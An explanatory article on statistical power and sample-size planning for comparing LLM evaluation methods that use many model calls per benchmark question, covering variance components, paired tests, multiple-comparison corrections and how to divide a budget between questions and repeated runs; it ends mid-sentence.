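# Choosing sample sizes when each benchmark instance needs many model calls

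## Why many model calls can still yield one observation

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with known correct outcomes that researchers use to measure how accurate AI systems are. The system tested is usually a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the simplest evaluation, the model answers each question once, and the researchers report the share of correct answers. Many systems now tested are procedures built around a model, such as sampling many answers and taking a vote, having several copies of the model debate, or letting the model use tools over many steps. These methods can raise accuracy, but each question may require dozens or hundreds of model calls. Anyone comparing two such methods has to decide how many questions to pay for, and the number of calls is a poor guide to how much evidence the comparison will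 provide.

An *instance* is one benchmark question or task, and N is the number of instances evaluated. A *call* is one request to a model. A *run* is one complete execution of a method on one instance; it uses m calls and returns one score. R is the number of runs per instance.

### One question, four methods

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

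With a single call, the model produces one solution and the evaluator marks it. In an example from Du and colleagues, one copy of the model answered 595, while another made an algebra error and answered 225. The score is 1 if the call produces the first solution and 0 if it produces the second.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several worked solutions to a question and returns the most frequent final answer. The main experiments used 40 samples. If the correct answer is 595 and 27 of the 40 solutions reach it, the method returns 595 and scores 1, the same score it would get if all 40 agreed on 595. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, so each question took 400 calls and produced ten scores.

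In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise. The number of calls depends on whether the initial answers count as a round. Du and colleagues mainly used three agents and two rounds, which makes six calls if the initial answers count as round 1, as in their illustrations. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the method with the same numbers of agents and rounds but counted nine responses, because they did not treat the initial answers as a round. *MADIAVE* (2025), which applies debate to inferring product attributes, multiplies agents by rounds, so two agents over five rounds make ten calls.

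The number of responses in a debate determines which baseline is a fair comparison. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Huang and colleagues measured 83.0% accuracy for the nine-response debate, which is above a vote over three samples (82.5%) but well below a vote over nine (88.2%). More recently, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average.

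Finally, an agent is a model that runs in a loop, issuing a command to a tool, receiving the output and choosing the next command. An agent would need at most a few steps to answer the gem question, but agents usually work on longer tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues with automated tests that check whether a repair works. Their 60,000 runs contained 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run.

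| Method | Calls in one run (m) | Scores from one run |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 1 |
| Self-consistency, 40 samples | 40 | 1 |
| Debate, three agents, two rounds | 6 or 9 | 1 |
| Tool-using agent | dozens | 1 |

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, complains that such evaluations "only give 1 bit back after doing a lot of work". The 40 answers behind a vote produce one score. Marking each answer separately would give 40 observations of a different method, the single call, but they would all be on the same question and carry no information about other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent draws, because the resulting error bars are wrong.

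A vote over many calls differs from an average of repeated runs because it changes the expected score. Suppose a model answers a certain true/false question correctly on 60% of calls. A 40-call vote is then right in about 87% of runs, counting ties as wrong. If the model is right on only 40% of calls, the vote is right in about 7% of runs. Averaging the scores of 40 single-call runs would leave the expected value at 60% or 40%.

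### Two sources of noise

Suppose a method runs four times on each of five instances, with these scores:

| Instance | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Each row shows *within-instance variance*. On instance C, for example, the method succeeds half the time even though the question stays the same. The last column shows *between-instance variance*, since A is easy for this method and E is too hard for it. An evaluator who ran each instance once could have reported 40% or 60%, and one who happened to pick only A and B would have reported an even higher score.

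The law of total variance states that the two parts add up. In words, the variance of a score from a randomly chosen instance and run equals the variance of the instances' expected scores, plus the average variance around those expected scores. In symbols, let s be the score, xᵢ the expected score on instance i, and σᵢ² the variance between runs on that instance. Then

Var(s) = Var(xᵢ) + E[σᵢ²].

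If the means in the table are the true expected scores, the between-instance part is 0.125. The within-instance part is the average of 0, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0, which is also 0.125. Together they make 0.25, the variance of all twenty scores. (Real estimates from so few runs need a correction, because the row means are themselves noisy.)

More runs on the same instances average away the within-instance part and leave the between-instance part where it was. More instances reduce both.

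When every score is 0 or 1, the total variance is p(1−p), where p is the mean accuracy. Two benchmarks with equal accuracy therefore have equal total variance, but they can split it differently between variation across questions and variation across repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The table questions differed more from one another than the logic questions did, and results on any given table question were more consistent across attempts.

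Real grids of instances and runs look much like the invented one. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration five times on 32 test points. Fifteen points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. Scores can vary widely between runs when tasks give partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Random sampling of tokens is an obvious cause, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post on the ICLR conference's site, also lists hardware, the environment an agent works in, and the evaluation procedure.

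### Why temperature zero is not a remedy

A model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so identical prompts should give identical text.

On ordinary servers, repeated calls with the same prompt often return different texts even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The calls produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

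The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and its routines add numbers in an order suited to the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. The same prompt can therefore get very slightly different token probabilities at different times, which can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. An older account attributed the problem to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes that account as incomplete, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the problem to batching.

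In a long run, one changed token can change the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two temperature-zero runs of the same agent on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and patched it in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

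Engineers can remove this effect by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical, though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and describes a seed for each request, which lets even runs above temperature zero repeat exactly. This helps people who host a model themselves, but customers of commercial services may not be able to change the temperature. An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, states that only the default of 1 is supported, and a user's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, describes the same restriction on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Even where exact repetition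 is possible, it is more useful for debugging than for measurement, because a perfect copy of a run adds no information about the method.

More importantly, an evaluator who lowers the temperature just to get steadier numbers ends up measuring a different method. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, yet its accuracy varied between runs by the same amount at both settings. Another agent's accuracy barely changed (63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero), so evaluators can't assume the size of the effect in advance. Lowering the temperature to zero would also defeat the purpose of self-consistency. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to get varied solutions, and at zero the 40 votes would be near-copies of one answer.

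Lowering the temperature may only convert within-instance noise, which repeated runs can average out, into between-instance noise, which they can't. Miller imagines true/false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-instance variance is then 1/12 and the within-instance variance 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails where it was below. The within-instance variance disappears, but the between-instance variance triples to 1/4. The total is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero repeated runs can't reduce any of it. In a variant where the chances run from 1/3 to 1, expected accuracy also shifts, from 2/3 to 3/4. Sida Wang found a similar tradeoff in real data from CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark. Total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8,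 but most of it was between instances at 0.2 and within instances at 0.8. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the goal is to study the model at the new one.

### This set of instances, or others like it

Whether variance between instances counts as noise depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's announcement, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

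Only within-instance variance matters for benchmark accuracy. The instances are fixed, so differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty, and an evaluator can estimate the accuracy as precisely as desired with enough runs. This applies to a company that tests an agent on the same 60 internal tasks the agent will perform every week. For generalized accuracy, between-instance variance matters too, because a different and equally good set of instances would have given a different result.

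Sida Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true/false questions deterministically, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model is better on those 100 questions, and more runs could not change that. But with a success rate of one half, the number of correct answers on a new set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is no basis for expecting the second model to win again. NIST likewise notes that some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

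Most published claims, such as "debate improves mathematical reasoning", are about a wider population of questions than the benchmark contains. The statistics then treat the benchmark instances as random draws from that population, which Miller calls a supposition about a hypothetical and unseen population. Benchmark builders seldom choose questions that way. An error bar for generalized accuracy reflects the chance variation in which questions were drawn, but not the error that arises if those questions are unlike the ones people care about.

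### What it means to detect a difference

To compare methods A and B, the evaluator should run both on the same instances and take the *paired difference*, A's score minus B's, on each one. With one run of each method per instance, this difference is 1, 0 or −1. It is 0 when both methods fail or both succeed, so much of the shared variation in difficulty cancels. If the methods were run on different instances, one might score higher only because its instances were easier. Pairing requires no extra model calls, and Miller shows that it reduces the noise whenever the two methods tend to succeed on the same instances.

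Some average difference will nearly always appear, even between a method and an exact copy of itself. The *significance level* is the accepted chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. At that level, if 1,000 teams each compared a method with its copy, about 50 would wrongly declare a difference.

*Power* is the chance of detecting a true difference of a stated size. Suppose A is truly three points better than B, and a design has 80% power to detect a three-point difference. If 1,000 teams used that design, about 800 would find the improvement and 200 would report no significant difference. The design would miss a one-point improvement far more often. The *minimum detectable difference*, written δ, is the smallest true difference that the design detects with the chosen power. When δ is ten points, a result of "no significant difference" is compatible with a real gain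 of five.

### The planning problem

An evaluator with a fixed budget controls the number of instances, the runs on each, the methods under comparison and the datasets. On one dataset the number of calls is

N × R × (m for the first method + m for the second + …),

and the costs of the datasets add up. Running all four methods from the gem question once on one instance takes about 81 calls, if the debate uses nine and the agent 31. A budget of 81,000 calls then buys 1,000 instances with one run each, or 250 instances with four runs each, or 200 instances from each of five datasets. In each case every method ends up with 1,000 scores, and the vote alone uses almost half the calls.

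Calls also differ in price. In a debate, an agent's later prompts include the other agents' answers, and an agent working in steps has a longer prompt at each step. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs averaged about 426,000 tokens each. Dropping the agent from the comparison might free enough money to test the other methods on many more instances, while running the agent a second time on every instance would be among the most expensive uses of the remaining budget. Whether that second run is worth more than new instances depends on how much of the variance in the paired differences is between instances rather than within them, and on how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect.

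## Theory: what difference a given number of instances can detect

Miller gives a formula for calculating the sample size from the target difference, the two kinds of variance and the number of runs.

### From paired differences to a sample size

Suppose an evaluator runs method A R_A times and method B R_B times on each of N instances, and subtracts B's mean score from A's on each one. The N paired differences vary partly because A's true advantage is larger on some instances than on others. Call this between-instance variance ω². The mean scores also carry noise from the runs. This noise has variance σ_A²/R_A for A and σ_B²/R_B for B, where σ_A² and σ_B² are the methods' within-instance variances, averaged over instances. The two methods' runs are independent of each other, so the variances add:

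V = ω² + σ_A²/R_A + σ_B²/R_B.

Pairing keeps ω² small when both methods find the same instances easy.

The evaluator reports the mean of the N differences. If the instances are independent draws, the standard error of that mean (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is SE = √(V/N).

At the 5% significance level, the evaluator declares a difference when the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces a result that extreme only 5% of the time. Now suppose the true difference is δ. The observed mean follows a bell curve centred on δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. To get 80% power, that point must sit exactly at the threshold:

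δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so δ = 2.80 SE.

Replacing SE with √(V/N) and solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 V / δ².

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples N. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and N rises by about a third.

In Miller's worked example, the target is a three-point difference, ω² is 1/9 and there is no within-instance noise. N is then 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 contains a small slip. Miller derives it from two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, but that correlation gives 1/12, and N falls to 727. (A correlation of 1/3 would give 1/9.)

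The assumption of no within-instance noise matters more. It suits a benchmark scored from the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, but most multi-call methods return a right or wrong answer that can change from run to run. If difficulty is spread evenly, each method has a within-instance variance of 1/6. Adding this variance for both methods to Miller's 1/9 raises N from 969 to nearly 3,900, so 1,000 questions may be far too few for a comparison with one run per method.

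The algebra is standard, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked it against real scores. For three pairs of open-weight models with accuracy gaps of 6 to 10 points, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size and found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of them. But the evaluator still has to judge whether the values of V and δ are realistic. The formula also assumes that instances are unrelated, so several questions about one passage provide less information than it assumes. In small samples the bell curve is a poor approximation, and an exact test is safer.

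### When each run is simply right or wrong

Most benchmarks score a run 1 or 0. With one run of each method, let b be the share of instances that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right. The *discordance rate*, d, is the share that exactly one method gets right, so d = b + c, while the accuracy difference is δ = b − c. The squared difference is 1 on every discordant instance and 0 elsewhere, so its average is d. Since a variance is the average square minus the square of the average,

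V = d − δ².

The sample-size formula becomes N = 7.85 (d − δ²)/δ², which is the same as 7.85 d/δ² − 7.85. Dropping the last term overstates N by only about eight instances, so for planning

N ≈ 7.85 d/δ², or δ ≈ 2.80 √(d/N).

The standard significance test for such data, McNemar's test, also uses only the discordant instances. In its large-sample form, the evaluator takes the number of instances that only A got right, subtracts the number that only B got right, and divides by the square root of the two numbers' sum. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. Sida Wang shows that the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the instances, gives practically the same answer in a large evaluation.

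*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) considers a case with 500 instances, a true gain of two points and disagreement on 10% of instances. The new method should win about 30 of the 50 disagreements and lose 20. That split gives a z-score of 10/√50, or 1.4, which is not significant. Significance would require a split of at least 32 to 18. Card and colleagues' simulation puts the power at about 25%, which the formula slightly overestimates at 29%. They estimate that 2,000 instances would raise the power to nearly 80%, in line with the formula's N of about 1,960.

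This table shows minimum detectable differences in percentage points, for one run of each method, 5% significance and 80% power:

| N | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 | d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | – | 17.7 | 21.7 |
| 100 | – | 8.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| 300 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

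The values come from the simpler formula, which slightly overestimates the detectable difference when N is small. At N = 100, keeping the δ² term would lower the value from 12.5 to 12.1.

A dash means that no true difference is detectable with 80% power. Two methods that disagree on 5% of instances can differ by at most five points, but at N = 100 the smallest detectable difference is 6.3 points by the formula. For any difference to be detectable, the expected number of disagreements must be at least about eight (N × d ≥ 7.85). This limit is easy to overlook. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, has about 26 test items per language. Its power table, which uses the 1% significance level, lists a detectable difference of 33.5 points for systems that disagree on 25% of those items. Such systems can differ by at most 25 points, so no difference would be detectable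 with that power.

The discordance rate is a property of the two methods being compared, not of the benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, compares ways of selecting video frames and ways of adding evidence. Adding evidence changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a 3.0-point gain from it was statistically stronger than a 3.5-point gain from better frame selection on the same number of questions.

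Run-to-run noise also contributes to d. For example, two runs of the invented method in the previous section's five-instance table would disagree on a quarter of instances on average. When an evaluator averages several runs, or a task gives partial credit, scores can fall between 0 and 1, so the general formula with V has to replace the one with d.

A pilot (a small first evaluation) or earlier results for the same methods on similar questions can provide an estimate of d. Card and colleagues compared 144 systems on the development and test sets of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The agreement rates between pairs of systems on the development set had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test set. This suggests that development data from the same source can give a good estimate of d. A pilot of 50 instances will give only a rough one. If d is really 0.20, such a pilot will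 typically contain between 7 and 13 disagreements, giving estimates from 0.14 to 0.26. It is sensible to calculate N for both ends of that range.

### Paired and unpaired analysis

An unpaired analysis treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. The variances of the two scores then add, and V is about 2p(1−p) when both accuracies are close to p. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* calculates how many questions are needed to detect a gain from 80% to 82%. An unpaired analysis needs 6,039. A paired analysis needs 2,941 if the models disagree on 15% of questions, and 1,372 if they disagree on 7%.

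Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, for models with an accuracy of about 50%. The middle column shows Wang's figures, which are the smallest observed gaps that count as significant. This is a weaker standard than 80% power, because a method whose true advantage equals the threshold would pass it only half the time. The last column converts these figures to minimum detectable differences.

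| Analysis | Observed gap needed (points) | True difference detected with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 | 15 |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one run | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 2–4 | 3–6 |

Averaging repeated runs of each instance multiplies the number of calls, but it helps a great deal in a paired analysis here, because most of the noise left after pairing is variation between runs of the same instance.

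Pairing requires the score on every instance, but published papers often give only the accuracies. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases is that the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1−p), the variance of a single method's score. A reader can therefore use the error bar for one score as a rough error bar for the difference between two. The rule also gives a value of V for planning when there is no pilot. V is about 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%, so detecting a three-point difference takes about 2,180, 1,400 and 785 instances respectively.

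The rule follows from a simple model. Suppose both methods have the same chance u of solving a given instance and succeed or fail independently. They then disagree on it with probability 2u(1−u). If u varies between instances according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1−p, which has mean p and puts most instances near 0 or 1, the average of 2u(1−u) is exactly p(1−p). Wang found that this prediction fitted most of the benchmarks examined, across more than 100,000 pairs of models.

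Kotawala's results agree with it, although they come from a different dataset. The rule implies that pairing halves the number of instances needed, since p(1−p) is half of 2p(1−p). In 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on four benchmarks, Kotawala found that the paired calculation required a median of 2.15 times fewer instances than the unpaired one. The saving ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 times, so a planner who relies on the typical value could be well off for a particular pair. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.)

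Wang's rule fails when models are close to guessing. On a four-option test such as MMLU, two models near chance behave almost independently, and V approaches 2p(1−p). The rule would then give half as many instances as the comparison needs. It can also fail when two methods share outputs. Wang's outliers on SWE-Bench-Verified came from a system that applied a deterministic filter instead of drawing a new prediction. Researchers often do something similar with multi-call methods, such as comparing two ways of combining the same 40 answers. Even without shared answers, a vote over 40 samples gives steadier results than a single call, so two voting methods built on one model will probably disagree less often than the rule predicts. A pilot is a better guide in these cases.

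Kotawala warns about another shortcut, which multiplies an unpaired sample size by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. This works if the unpaired calculation includes the variances of both methods. If it includes only one, the resulting N is about half what it should be. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this error gives 515 instead of 1,028. Calculating V directly from the paired differences avoids the problem.

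### What low power does to published gains

When a design with low power detects a real improvement, the estimated improvement will usually be too large, because only an unusually large observed gain can pass the significance threshold.

Suppose method A is truly three points better than B and the standard error of the comparison is four points, as it would be with 125 instances and a discordance rate of 0.20. The observed gain has to exceed 1.96 × 4, or 7.8 points, to be significant. No estimate close to the truth can pass. The true gain is 0.75 standard errors, and the formula for power in Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) is

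power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − δ/SE) + Φ(−1.96 − δ/SE),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With δ/SE = 0.75 this gives 0.113 + 0.003, or about 12%. If 1,000 teams ran the experiment, about 113 would report a significant gain and three a significant loss. The significant differences would average nearly 10 points in size, more than three times the true gain. If journals and readers paid attention only to those teams, the literature would contain a ten-point improvement that does not exist.

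Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below about 50%. Below 10% power, a significant result also has a considerable chance of being in the wrong direction. Their examples come from psychology and biology. In one, a study of 2,972 people reported that very attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely to have a daughter, though earlier research suggested that any true effect would be well under one point. Even if the true effect were one point, a significant result from that design would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would be about eight times too large on average.

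Card and colleagues raised the issue in language research. They examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that was then the main benchmark for new models, and compared the average improvement that papers reported with the smallest improvement each test set could detect. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, the average reported gain was 0.63 points and the minimum detectable difference was 1.62. On SST-2, with 1,821 items, the figures were 0.57 and 1.02. Larger test sets could detect smaller differences. On QQP, with almost 391,000 items, the average gain was 0.36 points and the minimum was 0.11. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements across the tasks came from comparisons with adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test, so these estimates rely on typical rates of agreement between models rather than the original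 data. The models are out of date, but any benchmark of similar size has the same limits when strong methods differ by a point or less.

Exaggerated gains also lead later studies to use too few instances. An evaluator who reads about a ten-point gain and uses it as δ, with d = 0.20, will choose N = 157. If the true gain is three points, the new study has only about 13% power, and any significant gain it finds will be exaggerated too. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend basing the assumed effect on a broad reading of outside evidence and trying a range of values. They also warn against relying on the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because it may be larger than any effect likely to exist. Their advice is sound for judging how far to trust a significant result, but the smallest gain worth having is still a reasonable δ for choosing N, because an evaluator may not mind missing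 anything smaller.

Putting the observed gain into the formula after the experiment doesn't help either, because the resulting "power" is just another form of the p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference). A result can also be significant even when the benchmark is too small for its purpose. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark with 10,042 questions, Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models, with a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

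Low power also leads to the opposite mistake, when readers take "no significant difference" to mean that two methods are equally good. An evaluator who wants to show that a cheap method matches an expensive one needs an equivalence test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the test requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within a chosen margin of ±m. The paper gives the sample size as N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m², for a claimed 80% power when the methods are truly equal. The actual power is only 60%, because the interval can extend past either end of the margin. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which makes N about 8.56 d/m². With d = 0.10 and a margin of two points, that is about 2,140 instances instead of 1,550.

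### Several methods on several datasets

Comparing four methods (a single call, self-consistency, debate and an agent) pairwise on five datasets takes 30 tests, six per dataset. If no method were better than any other and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false discovery at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, give 99.4% for 100 tests. Tests that share instances and methods are correlated, which changes these numbers, but the risk usually stays far above 5%.

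The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction: divide the significance level by the number of tests, k, and require every p-value to fall below 0.05/k. The chance of even one false discovery is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. In the sample-size formula, a larger number replaces 1.96. With d = 0.20, the effect is:

| Number of tests | Replaces 1.96 | N multiplied by | Minimum detectable difference at N = 500 (points) |
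|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 1.49 | 6.8 |
| 15 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 3.14 | 2.02 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 2.38 | 8.6 |

The first few extra tests increase the required N the most. Going from one test to five raises it by half, while going from 30 to 100 raises it by less than a fifth. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tests language models for hidden biases, had a significance level of about 0.001 after correction. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs, its minimum detectable difference was still four to five points.

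Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k−1) and so on, and stops at the first failure (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026). With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.030, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the threshold is 0.0167 throughout. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. But the average advantage is small. In simulations with right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found power of 21.9% with Holm and 21.0% with Bonferroni. It makes sense to choose N with the Bonferroni figures and analyse the results with Holm's method.

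When differences are large, many remain significant even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 27 methods for predicting from tabular data across 142 datasets, and 260 of the 351 pairs still differed significantly after a Holm-type correction. On *PolyRoute*'s leaderboard, 55 of 78 pairs of systems differed at the 1% level, and 48 of those remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

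Papers often summarise such experiments by counting the datasets on which a method was significantly better. Dror and colleagues point out that this count is not valid without a correction. Suppose the p-values in favour of a method on five datasets are 0.001, 0.004, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.200. Four are below 0.05, but the fourth is above its Holm threshold of 0.025, so the evaluator can claim an improvement on at least three datasets. Dror and colleagues recommend a Bonferroni-based count whenever the datasets may be related, and it also gives three here. For independent datasets, they suggest a more powerful count based on Fisher's method of combining p-values.

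A team that screens dozens of variants may accept a few false positives in return for more power. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant. It finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest of k p-values is no more than 0.05 × i/k, and accepts every result up to that rank. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to 166 tests, of which 77 passed. On average, no more than about four of 77 such findings should be false, but the procedure does not identify which ones. That is good enough for deciding what to study next, but not for a claim that rests on one comparison.

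The evaluator can also run fewer tests. Comparing the three multi-call methods only with the single call cuts the number of tests from 30 to 15. If the evaluator names one main comparison on one dataset, that result needs no correction. Either choice has to be made before anyone sees the scores, because a team that looks at all 30 comparisons and then reports the best one has still run 30 tests.

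## Theory: dividing a budget between instances and repeated runs

The sample-size formula gives the number of instances for a given V, but V depends on how many times each method runs on each instance. The best balance between instances and runs depends on their costs as well as the variances.

### The price of an instance and the price of a run

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a simple cost model. Each instance costs c_p to obtain, which covers such work as writing the question and verifying the answer. Each run costs c, including any scoring that the evaluator has to pay for again on every run. Testing one method R times on each of N instances therefore costs

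budget = N (c_p + R c).

Let σ_b² be the between-instance variance of the method's score and σ_w² its average within-instance variance. The variance of the measured accuracy is (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N. Replacing N with budget/(c_p + R c) and multiplying out gives

variance × budget = σ_b² c_p + σ_w² c + σ_b² c R + σ_w² c_p/R.

Only the last two terms depend on R. One grows with R, because extra runs leave less money for instances, and the other shrinks, because extra runs average away noise. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

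R* = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c)).

If adding an instance uses none of the budget beyond its runs, c_p is zero and the shrinking term disappears. One run per instance is then best, however noisy the method is, because new instances reduce both kinds of variance.

Runs come in whole numbers, which matters when R* is small. Comparing R runs with R + 1 directly shows that the extra run pays for itself when

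c_p/c > R(R + 1) × σ_b²/σ_w².

On the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, σ_w² was about 0.28 times σ_b². R* therefore exceeds 1 when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, which they describe as the point where repetition becomes worthwhile. But a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven runs (2/0.28).

The evaluator needs only rough estimates of the prices. Using half or twice the best number of runs per problem raises the variance by at most 12.5% and the minimum detectable difference by at most 6%. Zhou and colleagues used five runs per problem, which would be optimal if a problem cost as much as about 88 runs. If the true cost were ten times that, five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design. If it were a tenth of that, the interval would be 9% wider.

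Repeated runs usually help more when comparing two methods than when measuring one method's accuracy, because pairing cancels shared difficulty but not run noise. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, the within-instance variance of a single score is twice the between-instance variance. For the difference between two such methods whose expected scores have a correlation of 0.5, the within-instance variance is four times the between-instance variance.

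### Two methods at different prices

In a comparison, V = ω² + σ_A²/R_A + σ_B²/R_B, and each instance costs c_p + R_A c_A + R_B c_B. The evaluator wants the smallest product of the two. Setting its derivatives to zero gives each method its own version of the earlier formula:

R_A* = √(σ_A² c_p / (ω² c_A)) and R_B* = √(σ_B² c_p / (ω² c_B)).

Dividing one by the other removes ω² and c_p:

R_A/R_B = (σ_A/σ_B) × √(c_B/c_A).

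If the methods are equally noisy and A costs 40 times as much per run, B should run √40, or 6.3, times as often.

These formulas break down when instances are free, because both give zero and each method has to run at least once. The expensive method then stays at one run. Its price becomes part of the cost of adding an instance, and its run noise behaves like between-instance variance, since only more instances can reduce it. Making those substitutions gives the best number of runs for the cheap method:

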